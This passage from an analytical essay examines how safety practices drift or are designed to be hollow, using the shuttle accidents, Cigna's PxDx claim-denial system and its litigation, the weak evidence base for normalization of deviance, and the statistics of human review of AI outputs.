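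Gradual change is well documented in only a few cases, mainly the two shuttle cases and the software company that doubled its output. In several others, nobody recorded how people worked at the start, so the practice may have been poor from the first day.

### Which remedy fits which problem

The shuttle accidents are the clearest examples of a moving threshold. Reviews were held, but each started from what the previous one had accepted. Suppose a rule lets engineers accept up to 10% more wear than the previous review did. Ten such reviews could raise the limit to about 2.6 times the original. A second rule, requiring a completely new safety analysis once wear exceeds the original limit by 25%, would interrupt this at the third review. An independent technical authority suits this problem because someone has to preserve the reasons for the original limit and have the power to refuse increases.

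Such an authority would have achieved little at Bedford, because the pilots never asked anyone to relax the rule. When practice has drifted from the rule, managers first have to find out what people do, by watching them, searching recorded data or planting errors. They can then change the rule, the workload or the equipment.

Neither remedy fits every case. The Nimrod safety case needed competent work from the start. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed narrower classification criteria and better information about the airspace.

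### Drift or design: Cigna's PxDx system

A sign-off can also be empty by design. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In Cigna's system, called PxDx, software checked each procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. Former employees said doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

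Cigna's 300,000 denials took 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months, and Cigna would have had to pay for that time. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and was "not efficient".

ProPublica found other signs of planning. A former official who helped conceive the system said Cigna's lawyers had approved it. Doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so the doctors who signed the denials would seldom learn of any mistakes.

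Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna (2025) later denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The courts have not settled the matter. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of a proposed class action against Cigna continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna offered evidence of this and they offered none against it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients suing other insurers can face the same difficulty. Drozd allowed the remaining plaintiffs to claim that Cigna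 had breached its duty to plan members. According to Courthouse News, he thought merely having a medical director push the button conflicted with "the plain language of the plan".

That ruling decided whether the complaint was legally adequate, not whether it was true. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed with the same court in August, shows that the two sides were still taking evidence for a trial scheduled for 30 November 2027.

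On the published evidence, PxDx looks much more like design than drift. The most useful evidence for telling the two apart would be how long doctors spent on each case when PxDx was new. If they already took only a second or two, they had no careful practice to drift from. If they took several minutes at first and sped up gradually, drift would be more plausible. Staffing plans would also help, because they would show how much checking managers expected to pay for. Some of this evidence may be among the nearly 2.1 million pages that Cigna has given the plaintiffs.

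The software company that doubled its output falls in between. It chose the target openly, and anyone could have calculated that reviewers would have less time for each change, but nobody is known to have decided that human review should become less thorough.

Managers who discover drift may want to correct it, but those who designed a one-second review already know about it, so the pressure to change has to come from courts, regulators or customers.

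### How strong is the evidence for drift?

Most of the famous cases became famous because people died, and accident reports almost never include similar workplaces that had no disaster. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten out of 1,000 factories have a disaster and investigators find drift at nine of the ten. Whether this implicates drift depends on how common it is at the other 990. If the same search would find drift at 90% of them, factories with and without drift have the same 1% risk. If it would find drift at only 30%, the risk is about 2.9% with drift and 0.14% without it, a twentyfold difference.

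The academic literature does not fill this gap. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) examined 33 papers on safety in high-risk industries. Judging by the descriptions in its list, 13 were conceptual and only five involved interviewing or observing people at work. Most of the others analysed past accidents, malpractice claims and incident reports, or reviewed existing literature. One researcher coded all the papers, and the team did not grade their quality. The team described its own model of how deviance becomes normal as preliminary and untested.

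Barkett and colleagues supported their general theory with the review by Sedlar and colleagues, but the papers in that review were less consistent than Barkett's group suggests. Sedlar and colleagues put risk normalization, a gradual loss of the sense of danger, at the centre of their model. It appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but in only three of the 14 on healthcare, where production pressure was much more common. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that a culture of individual blame may keep risk normalization hidden in hospitals. But nurses and doctors may also depart from rules for other reasons, such as sparing a patient discomfort, without becoming less aware of risk.

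Hindsight also makes the evidence look stronger. Once investigators know that a seal failed, every earlier memo about seals reads like a warning. Some people did warn in writing beforehand, as Boisjoly did about the O-rings and Hawley about Patriot's automation, so hindsight did not create those warnings. But large organizations also receive warnings about things that never go wrong. In a fairer test, experts would read the records of organizations that had accidents and of similar ones that did not, with the outcomes removed, and pick out which had drifted furthest.

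Defenders of the theory can reply that it was meant to explain how capable people come to accept a danger, not to predict how often accidents follow. Barkett and colleagues also point out that organizations that have not failed tend to withhold the records needed for a fairer comparison. Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. Sedlar and colleagues describe observations and interviews in which train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster. They also cite Dillon and others, who found that reports of anomalies on shuttle missions declined in the years before each disaster. Dillon's group attributed the decline to normalization, though engineers may also have fixed some of the faults.

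This explanation depends on most deviations being harmless, because people would stop taking a shortcut that often hurt someone. Sedlar and colleagues cite work on the oil and gas industry which found that shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems. But this weakens any argument that a particular deviation must be dangerous. It also makes the theory hard to test, because if an accident and years without one both fit it, neither can count as evidence against it.

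A better test is whether practice keeps moving away from procedure when nothing goes wrong. The survey of business jets after the Bedford crash is one of the few large datasets that can test this. It covered only three years and an unusual group of operators, but it found no lasting trend, which suggests that drift is not inevitable. The evidence supports the view that drift can happen and that organizations should look for it, but not that it happens in every organization.

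### What is different about AI outputs

The shuttle's joint did not become safer between flights, but an AI system's work may improve, and less checking can then be reasonable. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a month, 1% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of those. Two errors a month get through. If a better system makes serious errors in only 0.1% of outputs, the company could drop the review entirely and let through one a month.

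But cheaper and better output also encourages people to produce more of it. If the company generates 20,000 outputs a month, the better system makes 20 serious errors. Without review, all 20 get through, so the total harm is ten times greater than before, even though each output is safer. If reviewers still caught 80%, only four would get through, but checking everything as carefully as they used to would take 20 times as many hours.

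A company has to measure the error rate separately from the review to know which situation it is in. It can't rely on the number of errors reviewers report, because that number depends on how carefully they check as well as how many errors there are. Similarly, the count of invented legal citations could fall while lawyers were checking less.

AI systems can also repeat one mistake across many outputs. A nurse who misreads a label usually affects one patient, but a flaw in a widely used model can affect every document it helps to write. PxDx is a simple example of this risk, since one entry on the list determined the outcome of thousands of claims.

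Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a year. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, there will be about ten errors in a typical year, and somebody will probably notice one. If instead there is a 0.1% chance each year that a shared flaw spoils all 10,000, the average number of errors is the same, but about 999 years in 1,000 will have no serious errors. A clean record is much weaker evidence when errors are shared. But a reviewer who finds a shared flaw in one output may be able to get it corrected in all of them.

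Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas people often can't say clearly whether an AI system's behaviour is an anomaly. That makes it harder to notice when the threshold for acceptable behaviour moves, because there may be no number to compare with last year's.

Finally, a person reviewing an AI system's work may know less than the system, whereas the Bedford pilots could test their controls and a nurse can recalculate a dose. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of questions correctly on a difficult science test, while the leading AI model in 2026 scores about 94%. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, and exam questions leave out much of what a reviewer knows about a real task.

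Still, simply asking for more independent judgement could make results worse. If one of those experts answered every question separately and overruled the model whenever they disagreed, the final score would fall from 94% to 65%. Reviewers would do better to treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate than as proof that the model is wrong. They can also concentrate on things they are better placed to judge, such as whether anyone authorized the action and whether its effects can be reversed.

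The article proposes that people practise regularly without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This could preserve reviewers' existing skills, but it would not help much with work that humans could never do well.
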